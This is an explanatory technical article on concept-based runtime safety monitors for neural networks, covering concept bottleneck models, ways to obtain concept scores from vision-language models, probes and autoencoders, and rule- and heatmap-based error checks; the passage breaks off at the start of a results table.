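# Runtime safety monitors built on human-interpretable concepts

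## What a concept-based runtime monitor is

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a deployed AI model and raises an alarm when one of the model's outputs may be wrong or unsafe. A concept-based monitor decides when to raise an alarm by scoring properties that have ordinary names. Suppose a car's camera system reports a person in one patch of an image. The monitor scores that patch for a head, an arm, a torso, a leg and a hand. If most of the scores are low, it raises an alarm, and the low scores show the reason, such as that there seems to be no head or hand where the camera system reported a person. Engineers have built monitors like this for driving systems, medical images and language models.

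Concept-based monitors are attractive because an operator or a safety assessor can read the reason for an alarm. This is worth little if the monitor misses errors that one that gives no readable reason would have caught, or if something other than the stated reason triggered the alarm, and both can happen.

Safety engineers used monitors long before they worked with neural networks. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. A simple program can check this by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle on its laser scanner. The check works because the laser directly measures a quantity that matters for safety. A camera produces pixels, and no sensible rule about pixels expresses "there is a pedestrian ahead". Rules about neuron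 values in the network that interprets the pixels do not help much either. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that such rules remain opaque and give little information about the system's safety. Concept scores are an attempt to provide quantities that a safety rule can use.

### What a monitor observes, and what follows an alarm

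A monitor can take its evidence from the model's input, its output, or its activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys methods of all three kinds and concludes that no single monitor covers every risk. Input checks catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtle ones. Activations carry more information about the cause of an error, but using them often requires a lot of computation. Output checks are simple, but they are weakened by neural networks' tendency to be confident and wrong in unfamiliar situations. The body-part monitor uses the image patch and the label "person", so it needs no access to the camera system's internals.

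Testing before deployment measures how often a model errs on prepared inputs with known correct answers. At run time, the correct answers are unknown. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) treats this as one of the special difficulties of monitoring perception, because the monitor must rely on indirect evidence: a second sensor, consistency over time, the network's own decision mechanism, or domain knowledge, such as the fact that people have heads. Monitoring supplements testing but cannot replace it, not least because the monitor also needs testing.

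Most monitors boil down to a number and a threshold. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot policies, gives the general form. The monitor computes a score $s(\tau_t)$ from everything observed up to time $t$, and it fires at the first moment when the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

A good score rarely crosses the threshold $\delta$ when a run goes well, and crosses it early when a run fails. Lowering $\delta$ makes alarms earlier but also produces more false alarms. If a car's camera system processes ten images a second and the monitor needs five of them to raise an alarm, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about seven metres before the alarm.

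An alarm has an effect only if the surrounding system responds to it, for instance by discarding the output, blocking the action, withholding an answer and passing the case to a person (abstention), or switching to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect component. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies cover detection but do not specify the response. Default responses can also create risks. Handing control to a human driver is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotic systems, treats monitoring, permission for an action and recovery as separate steps because detection alone cannot prevent harm.

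*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to write down, for every condition they monitor, the signal, the threshold, the required response with its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. An engineer could do this for both "reported person without head or hands" and "activations outside their usual region", but whoever has to resolve the second event will have much less information to work with.

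### Monitors without named parts

A black-box monitor makes its decision without using anything a person can name. The kind that needs the least computation uses the model's own confidence. A classifier's last step is usually softmax, which turns its raw scores $z_i$ into positive numbers that add up to 1 by computing $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these numbers is low. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan show that this method can fail badly. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then presented 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the softmax output put a probability between 0.95 and 1 on some digit.

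Activation-pattern monitors check neurons inside the network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records which neurons in a layer near the end of the network are on (above zero) and which are off, for every training image that the network classifies correctly. At runtime, the monitor compares the pattern for a new image with the stored patterns for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if it differs from all of them in more than $\gamma$ neurons. People can learn little from an alarm except that the pattern is unfamiliar for that class.

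Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. Some do so with distances between activations. Dario and colleagues built a simpler one for a model that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft: it computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of each image and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training set. (Brightness does have a human name, so the border between black-box and concept-based monitors is a little fuzzy. But a brightness score has no bearing on whether the model put the runway in the right place.)

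These detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, but a network can still be right on an unfamiliar input. When Dario and colleagues added mild random noise to the test images, their detector rejected nearly all of them, including the 68% on which the runway model was right. Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs, which an out-of-distribution detector doesn't flag.

### The concept bottleneck model

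Most concept-based monitors descend from a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put into its present form. The input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, such as the pixels of an image patch. A concept detector $g: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^k$ turns it into $k$ concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A decision layer $f: \mathbb{R}^k \to \mathbb{R}$ turns the scores into a prediction:

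$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The decision layer receives only the concept scores, which form a bottleneck because the image can affect the label only through these few named numbers. A score can still carry more information than its name covers, a problem researchers call leakage.

In an example with invented numbers, the decision layer adds up the five body-part scores, doubles the sum, subtracts 5, and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A patch gets 0.1 for head, 0.2 for arm, 0.7 for torso, 0.6 for leg and 0.1 for hand. The sum is 1.7, and $\sigma(2 \times 1.7 - 5) = \sigma(-1.6) \approx 0.17$. The camera system reported a person, but the bottleneck model assigns that a probability of only 17%, so the monitor raises an alarm.

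Training such a model requires examples with both a label $y$ and concept annotations $c$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train one. Here, $L_Y$ is the penalty for a wrong label and $L_C$ is the penalty for wrong concepts, each summed over the training examples.

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept annotations by minimising $L_C(g(x), c)$. It fits $f$ separately by minimising $L_Y(f(c), y)$, so that $f$ learns from the true concept values and meets predicted ones only in use.
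- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then minimises $L_Y(f(\hat{g}(x)), y)$. Here $f$ can adapt to the mistakes that $g$ makes.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. As it approaches zero, the model turns into an ordinary black box with some oddly labelled neurons in the middle.

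The comparison used 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For the X-rays, the label was arthritis severity and the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. For the photographs, the label was the species and the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Training | X-rays: root mean square error on a 0–3 scale | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
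| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it lowers accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points, depending on the training. The X-rays are an easy case because radiologists use those same findings to assign the severity grade, so the concepts nearly define the label. It is less clear how closely five body parts define "person" in a street scene.

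A person can correct a concept score, and the model then recomputes the decision. This ability to intervene distinguishes the design from a network that only predicts concepts as a side output. Suppose an operator looks at the patch from the invented example, sees someone in a hood and a long coat, and sets head and arm to 1. The sum rises to 3.4 and the output to about 0.86, so the monitor withdraws the alarm.

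Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true annotations. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best once all ten were correct, which makes sense because $f$ had learned from true values. Feeding the true values to one jointly trained model made its predictions slightly worse. Its $\lambda$ was only 0.01, and its scores had drifted away from the findings they were supposed to represent.

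Koh and colleagues call the results of the bird experiments optimistic because the simulated expert never misidentified a concept. Five years later, Sinha and Zhang (2025) still listed the effectiveness of human intervention as an open question in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*.

### Inside the model or beside it

There are two places to put a bottleneck, and the explanations that come out of them differ in what they explain.

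A developer can build a concept-based monitor into the model it monitors. The model then computes its answer from the concept scores, so (leakage aside) a list of the scores explains that answer. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant that uses the label $y$ as the alarm, where $y$ is 1 if the image contains an anomaly and 0 if it does not.

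The developer can instead leave the monitored model unchanged and put a small bottleneck model next to it. The body-part example comes from a driving monitor of this type, described in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023). The monitor classifies each patch independently and raises an alarm when its class differs from the object detector's. Here the scores explain why the monitor rejected the person, but not why the object detector reported one. The detector may have reacted to the outline of a coat on a hook or to something no human would think of, and the monitor can't reveal the cause because it has only the patch and the label. An engineer who wants to repair the detector learns where it failed but has to find out why some other way.

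Intervention is limited in the same way, because correcting a score in the separate monitor changes the alarm but not the object detector's output. A monitor that computes its concept scores from the monitored model's activations is more closely tied to the model's reasoning. But Koh and colleagues note that even when activations predict a concept well, it is hard to test whether the concept affects the model's final prediction.

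Separate monitors are still popular for practical reasons. Keser and colleagues argue that a monitor tied to one network must be adapted every time that network is updated, which is costly and error-prone, whereas a monitor that uses only inputs and outputs can stay unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues add that a separate safety team can develop it. However, a separate monitor is a second model that makes its own errors, so when it raises an alarm because it disagrees with the network, either model may be wrong.

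A monitor that examines only what the object detector reports also cannot catch a pedestrian the detector misses, because there is no patch to examine. To catch such errors, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, ran a body-part detector alongside the person detector. This cut the number of missed people by up to a factor of nine compared with a baseline trained only on whole persons.

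### Three meanings of "transparent"

Writers on the subject use "transparent" and "interpretable" for properties that do not always come together.

The weakest is that someone can trace an alarm to concept scores, for example to low scores for head, arm and hand. Any monitor with a bottleneck allows this, even when the decision layer is a small neural network, as in the main X-ray models of Koh and colleagues, where $f$ has three layers. With such a network, an assessor can see the input scores and the output, and can change a score to see what happens, but has no rule to read.

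Having rules that people can read and edit is a stronger property. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023) uses rules written as sentences. A person detection must include facial landmarks, a palm and legs, and a separate detector checks for each of these. Before the car is on the road, an engineer can read the facial landmarks rule, notice that it fails for a pedestrian walking away from the camera, and rewrite it. The engineer cannot read the leg detector in the same way, because it is a neural network trained on a synthesised set of leg images. Even a clear rule depends on the accuracy of the detectors' scores.

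The remaining property is correctability, meaning that a person can check a single concept against the image, overrule its score, and get a new decision. The person must be able to judge the concept and have time to do so. A radiologist has that time, but a driver can't check concepts when ten images arrive every second.

A model that is easier to read can gain less from having its concepts corrected. Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer $f$ of their X-ray model with a single linear layer, with one weight for each of the ten findings. Accuracy without correction stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts helped less than before. They found this surprising and had no explanation for it.

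### Measuring alarms

Each output is either right or wrong, and the monitor either raises an alarm or does not. The standard measures of a monitor's performance come from counting how often each of the four combinations occurs.

- Precision is the share of alarms that point to real errors.
- Recall is the share of errors that trigger an alarm.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm.
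- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It does not depend on any particular threshold.

In the driving example, low precision means needless braking, while low recall means that invented pedestrians get through.

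Recall and the false positive rate can both look respectable while precision is terrible. Take a model that gets 1% of its outputs wrong, and a monitor with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 50 | 495 | 545 |
| No alarm | 50 | 9,405 | 9,455 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 545 alarms, about 9%, are real errors. The 5% is a small share, but it is a share of a very large group. With $r$ for recall, $\phi$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the share of outputs that are wrong,

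$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + \phi(1-\pi)}$$

If the model got 20% of its outputs wrong, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 71%. At an error rate of 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half the alarms to be real. A test set with a much higher error rate than the monitor will meet in use can therefore make its alarms look much more reliable than they will be. AUROC does not reflect this difference, because it does not depend on how common errors are.

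Tightening a monitor usually improves one measure and worsens another, as the activation-pattern monitor for handwritten digits shows. With $\gamma = 0$, where any pattern not seen before raises an alarm, it flagged 7.66% of images, and 10.7% of those were misclassified. With $\gamma = 2$, it flagged 0.6%, and 31.7% of those were misclassified. The network misclassified 1.19% of all images, which implies that recall fell from roughly 69% to 16%.

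Errors were far more common than 1% in the runway experiment, where the model was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues put three monitors in a row: one that checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the conditions the system was designed for, the out-of-distribution detector described above, and an activation monitor. Together they caught about half of the errors. They also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images, so only about 24% of the outputs they rejected were actually wrong. Dario and colleagues judged that monitors that reject this many correct outputs are not yet fit for safety-critical use.

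## How a monitor obtains scores for named concepts

A concept-based monitor depends on each score measuring the concept it is named after. If the "head" score in the body-part monitor responds to any round shape, the monitor may accept a traffic sign as part of a pedestrian, and its explanation will mislead readers. Engineers have four main ways to build a concept detector, which differ in the effort they require and in how they link each score to its concept.

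### Four ways to build a concept detector

The most direct way to obtain concept scores is to train a neural network on images that people have labelled for each concept, as Koh and colleagues did with X-rays and bird photographs. The network then outputs a score for each concept when given an image. The main drawback is the labelling work. Marking 112 attributes in 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements, medical concepts need a specialist to label them, and adding a concept means going through the images again.

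A vision-language model (VLM) can replace the annotators. CLIP, a widely used one, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space. Its developers trained it on captioned images, so that a picture and its caption point in similar directions. The concept score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector $a$ and the phrase's vector $b$:

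$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a phrase's vector is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The engineer trains nothing and can add a concept by writing a phrase. Running a vision-language model (VLM) on every input takes a lot of computation, so many engineers use it once to label a training set and train a smaller detector on those labels. Some VLMs give labels directly. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, and LLaVA answers questions about an image.

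A probe uses the monitored model's activations. The engineer collects examples with the concept and examples without it, runs the model on both, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. An even simpler version subtracts one average from the other. If $\mu_+$ is the mean activation vector with the concept and $\mu_-$ the mean without it, the score for new activations $a$ is

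$$s(a) = (\mu_+ - \mu_-) \cdot a$$

Probes need access to the model's internals and a set of examples for each concept. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, such as messages that do and don't make a threat. The engineer has to refit the probes whenever the model changes. Probes add almost no computation at run time because they use activations the model has already produced.

A sparse autoencoder also works on activations, but it needs no concept labels. It is a small network that turns the activations $a$ into a long list of features $h$, then tries to rebuild $a$ from them. Training minimises

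$$\|a - \hat{a}(h)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |h_j|$$

The second term pushes most features to zero, so that a handful of active features must account for each input. This produces a large set of unnamed scores, and someone must name each feature by looking at what activates it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to name the features and to annotate a subset of the images with the named concepts.

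Training the autoencoder takes computation, and the engineer can't choose which concepts it learns. A safety rule may need a concept, such as "hand", for which the autoencoder has no feature. De Santis and colleagues see an advantage in letting the autoencoder find the concepts, since those that people choose in advance may predict the label poorly or be impossible to learn from the available data. Their models outperformed earlier concept bottleneck models that used equally few concepts per decision. But "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours," De Santis says in MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*.

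### Mapping a model's activations into a VLM's space

CLIP's score for "wheels" depends only on the image, so it gives no information about the monitored model. A probe depends on the monitored model but needs examples for every concept. The method in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska et al., 2024) avoids both problems. It relies on a finding from *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei et al., 2023) that a simple function can map one vision model's representations into another's space.

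The monitored model in their case study was ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes such as truck, plane and frog. Its encoder $f_{enc}$ turns an image $x$ into a vector $z$ of 512 numbers, and its head, a single linear layer, turns $z$ into class scores. CLIP's vectors also have 512 numbers. The map between the two spaces is affine, which means that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

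$$r(z) = Mz + d$$

To find $M$ and $d$, Mangal and colleagues ran both models on the same $N$ training images and minimised the average squared distance between the mapped ResNet vector and the vector from CLIP's image encoder $g_{img}$:

$$\min_{M,d} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| M f_{enc}(x_i) + d - g_{img}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

A monitor can obtain concept scores using images without concept labels. Each concept is described in several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and CLIP's text vectors for those captions are averaged into one concept vector $q$. The concept score for an image $x$ is $\cos(r(f_{enc}(x)), q)$, where $f_{enc}$ is the image encoder and $r$ maps its output into CLIP's vector space.

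A monitor that uses these scores doesn't have to run CLIP on new images. The engineer computes the concept vectors in advance, so each input requires one matrix multiplication and one cosine per concept.

The map is only approximate. On test images it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, and some mapped vectors were wrong. ResNet18 classified one picture of a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when given the picture directly, but the mapped ResNet vector was closest to "ship". Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two spaces do not match perfectly. It also points to a weakness in using such scores to catch errors. If the encoder represents a plane as ship-like, concept scores computed from its output will tend to agree with the wrong answer. CLIP's own scores for the image would have been more likely to expose the mistake.

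Moayeri and colleagues found that linear alignment works worse when the target space has more dimensions than the source, so the equal sizes here are favourable. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses this kind of map to describe in words the features behind a classifier's decision.

### Rules that compare two concepts

A cosine similarity of, say, 0.24 between an image and the word "metallic" means little by itself. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate cones in the shared space, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes, so there is no natural threshold above which a concept counts as present. Comparing the same image's similarity to two phrases avoids the need for such a threshold.

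Mangal and colleagues build their rules from such comparisons, which they call strength predicates. The predicate "metallic > ears" is true for an image if the image scores higher for "metallic" than for "ears". In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, the mapped image vector is (4, 3), the vector for "metallic" is (1, 0) and the vector for "ears" is (0, 1). The image vector's cosine is 0.8 with "metallic" and 0.6 with "ears", so the predicate is true.

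Their specification language, Con<sub>spec</sub>, contains strength predicates, a predicate for the classifier's answer, and the logical words "not", "and" and "or". One rule in it is

$$\text{predict}(x, \text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

If the classifier answers "truck", "wheels" should score higher than "ears". The language also has a shorthand, *hasCon*, which means that a concept scores higher than every other concept on a list, usually of concepts that don't belong in the image. Engineers can use it to write rules that go from concepts to the classifier's answer. For example, if an image has "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears", the answer should be "truck" or "car".

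Mangal and colleagues expect experts to write such rules, but for their experiment they derived the rules from human annotations of 18 concepts. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant concepts (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons for trucks, and all ten classes together gave 522. On test images of trucks, the comparisons held at consistently high rates, except for those involving "text".

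The comparisons also have a convenient mathematical form. The length of the mapped vector appears on both sides and cancels out, so concept 1 is stronger than concept 2 exactly when

$$(Mz + d) \cdot \left( \frac{q_1}{\|q_1\|} - \frac{q_2}{\|q_2\|} \right) > 0$$

This is a linear inequality in $z$, so a standard solver can search a whole region of activations for a violation, such as a point that the head classifies as a truck although "ears" is stronger than "wheels". Mangal and colleagues searched boxes that covered the range of each activation among images classified as trucks or cars. Each search took at most a few seconds, but the rules held only in small regions. Some boxes had no violations only because they contained a single image. Many violations came from noise in the boxes, which include combinations of activations that real images may never produce.

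A runtime monitor does not face that difficulty, because it checks a rule only on the current image's activations. Mangal and colleagues left runtime monitoring to future work. Researchers have since collected such comparisons into class profiles called semantic heatmaps.

### How good VLM labels are

All of this assumes that a VLM applies a label such as "metallic" to the same images a person would. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They used three image collections with reference labels for their concepts: computer-rendered coloured objects (Shapes3D, 42 concepts), celebrity faces (CelebA, 39) and the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used (CUB, 112). They gave CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA the same fixed lists of concepts and compared their labels with the reference ones.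 The table gives precision and then recall, averaged across concepts.

| VLM | Coloured objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The VLMs do worst on the images that a person would find easiest. Debole and colleagues suspect that the VLMs had seen plenty of colours and shapes in training but few rendered scenes like these. Grounding DINO comes close to the reference labels on birds but does badly on coloured objects, so an engineer can't assume that a VLM that labels one kind of image well will also label another well.

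Bottleneck models trained on VLM labels can predict well even when their concept scores are poor. One such model, the label-free CBM, trains its detector to reproduce CLIP's similarities. It was compared with a model trained on reference concept labels, using the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for predictions and disentanglement for concepts. Disentanglement is 1 if each score carries information about only one concept, and 0 if each score depends equally on all of them. On the coloured objects, where the task was to spot a red pill shape, the label-free model had an F1 of 0.96 against 0.99 for the reference model, but a disentanglement of 0.28 against 0.99. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender, a test of predictions alone would have favoured the label-free model, which had an F1 of 0.99 against 0.95 but a disentanglement of 0.29 against 0.74.

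These VLMs are small by current standards, and Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of their cost. Newer models still make systematic mistakes. *DifFRACT* (2026), a paper on image generators, compares labels from the VLM Qwen3.6 with those of human annotators. In its main experiments, every comparison came out in the same direction with either set of labels. But in one experiment, the VLM labelled 53 of 114 stick-like objects as clear baseball bats when the annotators no longer recognised any of them as bats. The VLM's agreement with the annotators in that experiment was 0.49, compared with 0.79 between the annotators themselves.

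*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* uses VLM labels for factory inspection. Gemma 3, a VLM, describes 5% of the images and extracts up to five concepts from each description. It then merges the few hundred results into fewer than fifty, and CLIP's text encoder helps remove near-duplicates. Finally, Gemma 3 labels each concept as true or false for every image, and a small network learns from these labels.

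On 400 images that people had also labelled, the automatic labels were 91.3% accurate. A closer check on pictures of hazelnuts gives a less flattering result:

| Concepts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Typical of normal hazelnuts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Typical of defects | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Accuracy is misleading for rare concepts, because a labeller that never marks them will still be right about most images. Gemma 3's labels are least reliable for the concepts that matter most to an alarm. Much of this unreliability came from diffuse properties such as "uneven tone", which experts may also disagree about. The prompt also stated whether the object was defective and, if so, which defect it had. A label such as "hole" could therefore come from the prompt instead of the image, but the trained detector does not receive this information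 in use.

A small number of human labels can make concept scores much more accurate and better calibrated. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) trained a Gaussian process on VLM image vectors and 340 human-labelled images per collection. This statistical method predicts a concept from labelled images nearby and becomes less certain when none are near. On photographs of skin lesions, the F1 score for concepts was 0.67 with CLIP's vectors, against 0.42 for the three methods that relied on VLM labels alone. The new method's probabilities were also closer to the true frequencies, with a calibration error of at most 0.04 across the four collections, against 0.14 to 0.89 for the VLM-only methods. Well-calibrated probabilities are useful in a monitor that compares concept scores with a threshold.

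The Gaussian process may not always be necessary. An ordinary linear probe on image vectors from another model, DINOv3, did about as well or better on skin lesions and faces. The image vectors often seem to contain the concept, but matching them with a phrase seems to be a poor way to find it.

### How a detector can have the wrong name

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied wrongly named concepts using images whose true concepts they knew. Each image shows one geometric object with a colour, a shape and a texture, such as a red striped square. The researchers trained concept detectors on a frozen model's activations, using different sources of labels, and passed the scores to two decision layers. One layer learned how to classify images from the scores, while the other applied the correct rule for getting from concepts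 to classes, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| True labels on very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

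The learned layer is almost perfect in every row because it can adapt to whatever the scores encode. On CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the named concepts with random directions in activation space. When they used as many directions as there were concepts, class accuracy was close to that with the named concepts.

Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO's detector is right about 85% of the concepts, but applying the correct rule to its scores gives the right class only 4% of the time, barely better than guessing among 36 classes. It had trouble detecting concepts that were present, but a detector can still have high concept accuracy by being right about the absent ones.

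The row with random noise shows that noisy labels do not always ruin a detector. What matters is whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Let $\tilde{c}(x)$ be the automatic label, $c^*(x)$ the true one and $f(x)$ the activations. A detector trained on the automatic labels is also the best one for the true labels only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\right] = 0$$

so that the mistakes are unrelated to anything in the activations. Random mistakes largely cancel out. But if a VLM marks "boat" whenever it detects the texture of water, its mistakes go along with the activations for water, and the detector learns to respond to water under the name "boat". It will look accurate on any test set in which boats are on water and water usually has boats. Pictures of empty lakes and of boats on trailers would reveal the problem.

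Human labels do not prevent this if the training images differ too much from the task's images. The probe in the last row of the table was trained with correct labels, but on images that looked very different from the task's, such as abstract striped patterns for "striped". It was 98% accurate on images like those it had trained on and 77% accurate on the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest checking for this problem by training a classifier to tell the activations of the two sets of images apart, which requires no concept labels from the task. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less an engineer should trust the probe. In their experiments, the classifier's success had a correlation above 0.9 with the probe's actual loss of accuracy.

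Sparse autoencoder features have a different problem. They are named after they are learned, usually from a limited number of examples, so a name may not cover everything the feature responds to. A feature whose strongest examples all show wheels might also respond to plates and clocks. The user study in *CFM* (2026), which presents a vision model with autoencoder concepts, suggests that names are less reliable for features that are active on many images. People found these features less consistent and harder to name clearly.

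Machine-written names can still be as good as human ones. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated names for a language model's concepts without knowing who had written them, and gave one of the top two ratings to machine-written names 79% of the time and to human-written names 63% of the time. Those ratings measure how well a name fits a list of words drawn from the model for each concept. A safety monitor also needs the concept's score to be high whenever the named thing is present and low when it is absent, which only a test on labelled examples can establish.

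## Checking a classifier's answer against the concepts it should show

A monitor needs a rule for turning concept scores into an alarm. The most obvious rule is to check whether the scores fit the classifier's answer. If the classifier labels an image "truck" but the image scores higher for "ears" than for "wheels", either the answer or the scores are probably wrong.

Mangal and colleagues wrote rules of this kind as strict implications, which would make a poor monitor. Suppose each of their 72 comparisons for trucks held for 95% of correctly classified trucks, and the comparisons failed independently. Only about 2.5% of those trucks would pass all 72, and the rest would trigger false alarms. Real comparisons often fail together, which reduces the number of false alarms, but a monitor still has to tolerate some violations. Two methods published in 2025 tolerate them in different ways.

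### Semantic heatmaps

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) turned these comparisons into a runtime monitor in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. They used a ResNet18 classifier with 18 concepts and mapped its activations into CLIP's space, as Mangal and colleagues had done. Each ordered pair of concepts gives one comparison, such as "wheels > ears", for a total of 18 × 18 = 324. A semantic heatmap is a grid with one cell per comparison. For a single image, a cell is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if false. For a group of images, the cell is the share of images for which the comparison is true.

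The monitor needs two group heatmaps for each class. For "truck", one comes from images that the classifier correctly labelled "truck", and the other from images that it wrongly labelled "truck". The monitor rounds every share of at least 0.6 up to 1 and every smaller share down to 0. When the classifier labels a new image "truck", the monitor builds that image's own heatmap and measures its overlap with each of the two. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells that are 1 in both heatmaps divided by the number that are 1 in at least one:

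$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the new heatmap overlaps more with the one from wrong answers.

In an invented example with three concepts, a classifier has labelled a new image "truck". The image scores 0.24 for "metallic", 0.22 for "ears" and 0.19 for "wheels".

| Comparison | Share among correct "truck" answers | Share among wrong "truck" answers | New image |
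|---|---|---|---|
| wheels > ears | 0.95 → 1 | 0.35 → 0 | 0 |
| ears > wheels | 0.05 → 0 | 0.65 → 1 | 1 |
| metallic > ears | 0.90 → 1 | 0.55 → 0 | 1 |
| ears > metallic | 0.10 → 0 | 0.45 → 0 | 0 |
| wheels > metallic | 0.50 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 | 0 |
| metallic > wheels | 0.50 → 0 | 0.70 → 1 | 1 |

The new image's heatmap shares one cell with the heatmap for correct answers, out of four cells that are 1 in either, so the IoU is 0.25. It shares two cells with the heatmap for wrong answers, out of three such cells, so the IoU is 0.67, and the monitor raises an alarm. An operator can see that "ears" scored above "wheels", which is unusual for a truck.

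The 324 cells are partly redundant. Eighteen of them compare a concept with itself and are never true, and the other 306 form 153 pairs of opposites. An image's heatmap depends only on the order of its 18 scores, so the monitor does not account for how far apart they are. The heatmap is the same whether "wheels" scores slightly higher than "ears" or much higher.

### What the heatmaps caught

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor on RIVAL10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the 5,000 test images correctly and got 163 wrong. The tests covered those ordinary errors and adversarial images, which are altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. For each attack, they altered every test image, built the heatmaps from 75% of the images and tested the monitor on the rest.

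| Attack | Adversarial images caught | Clean images passed |
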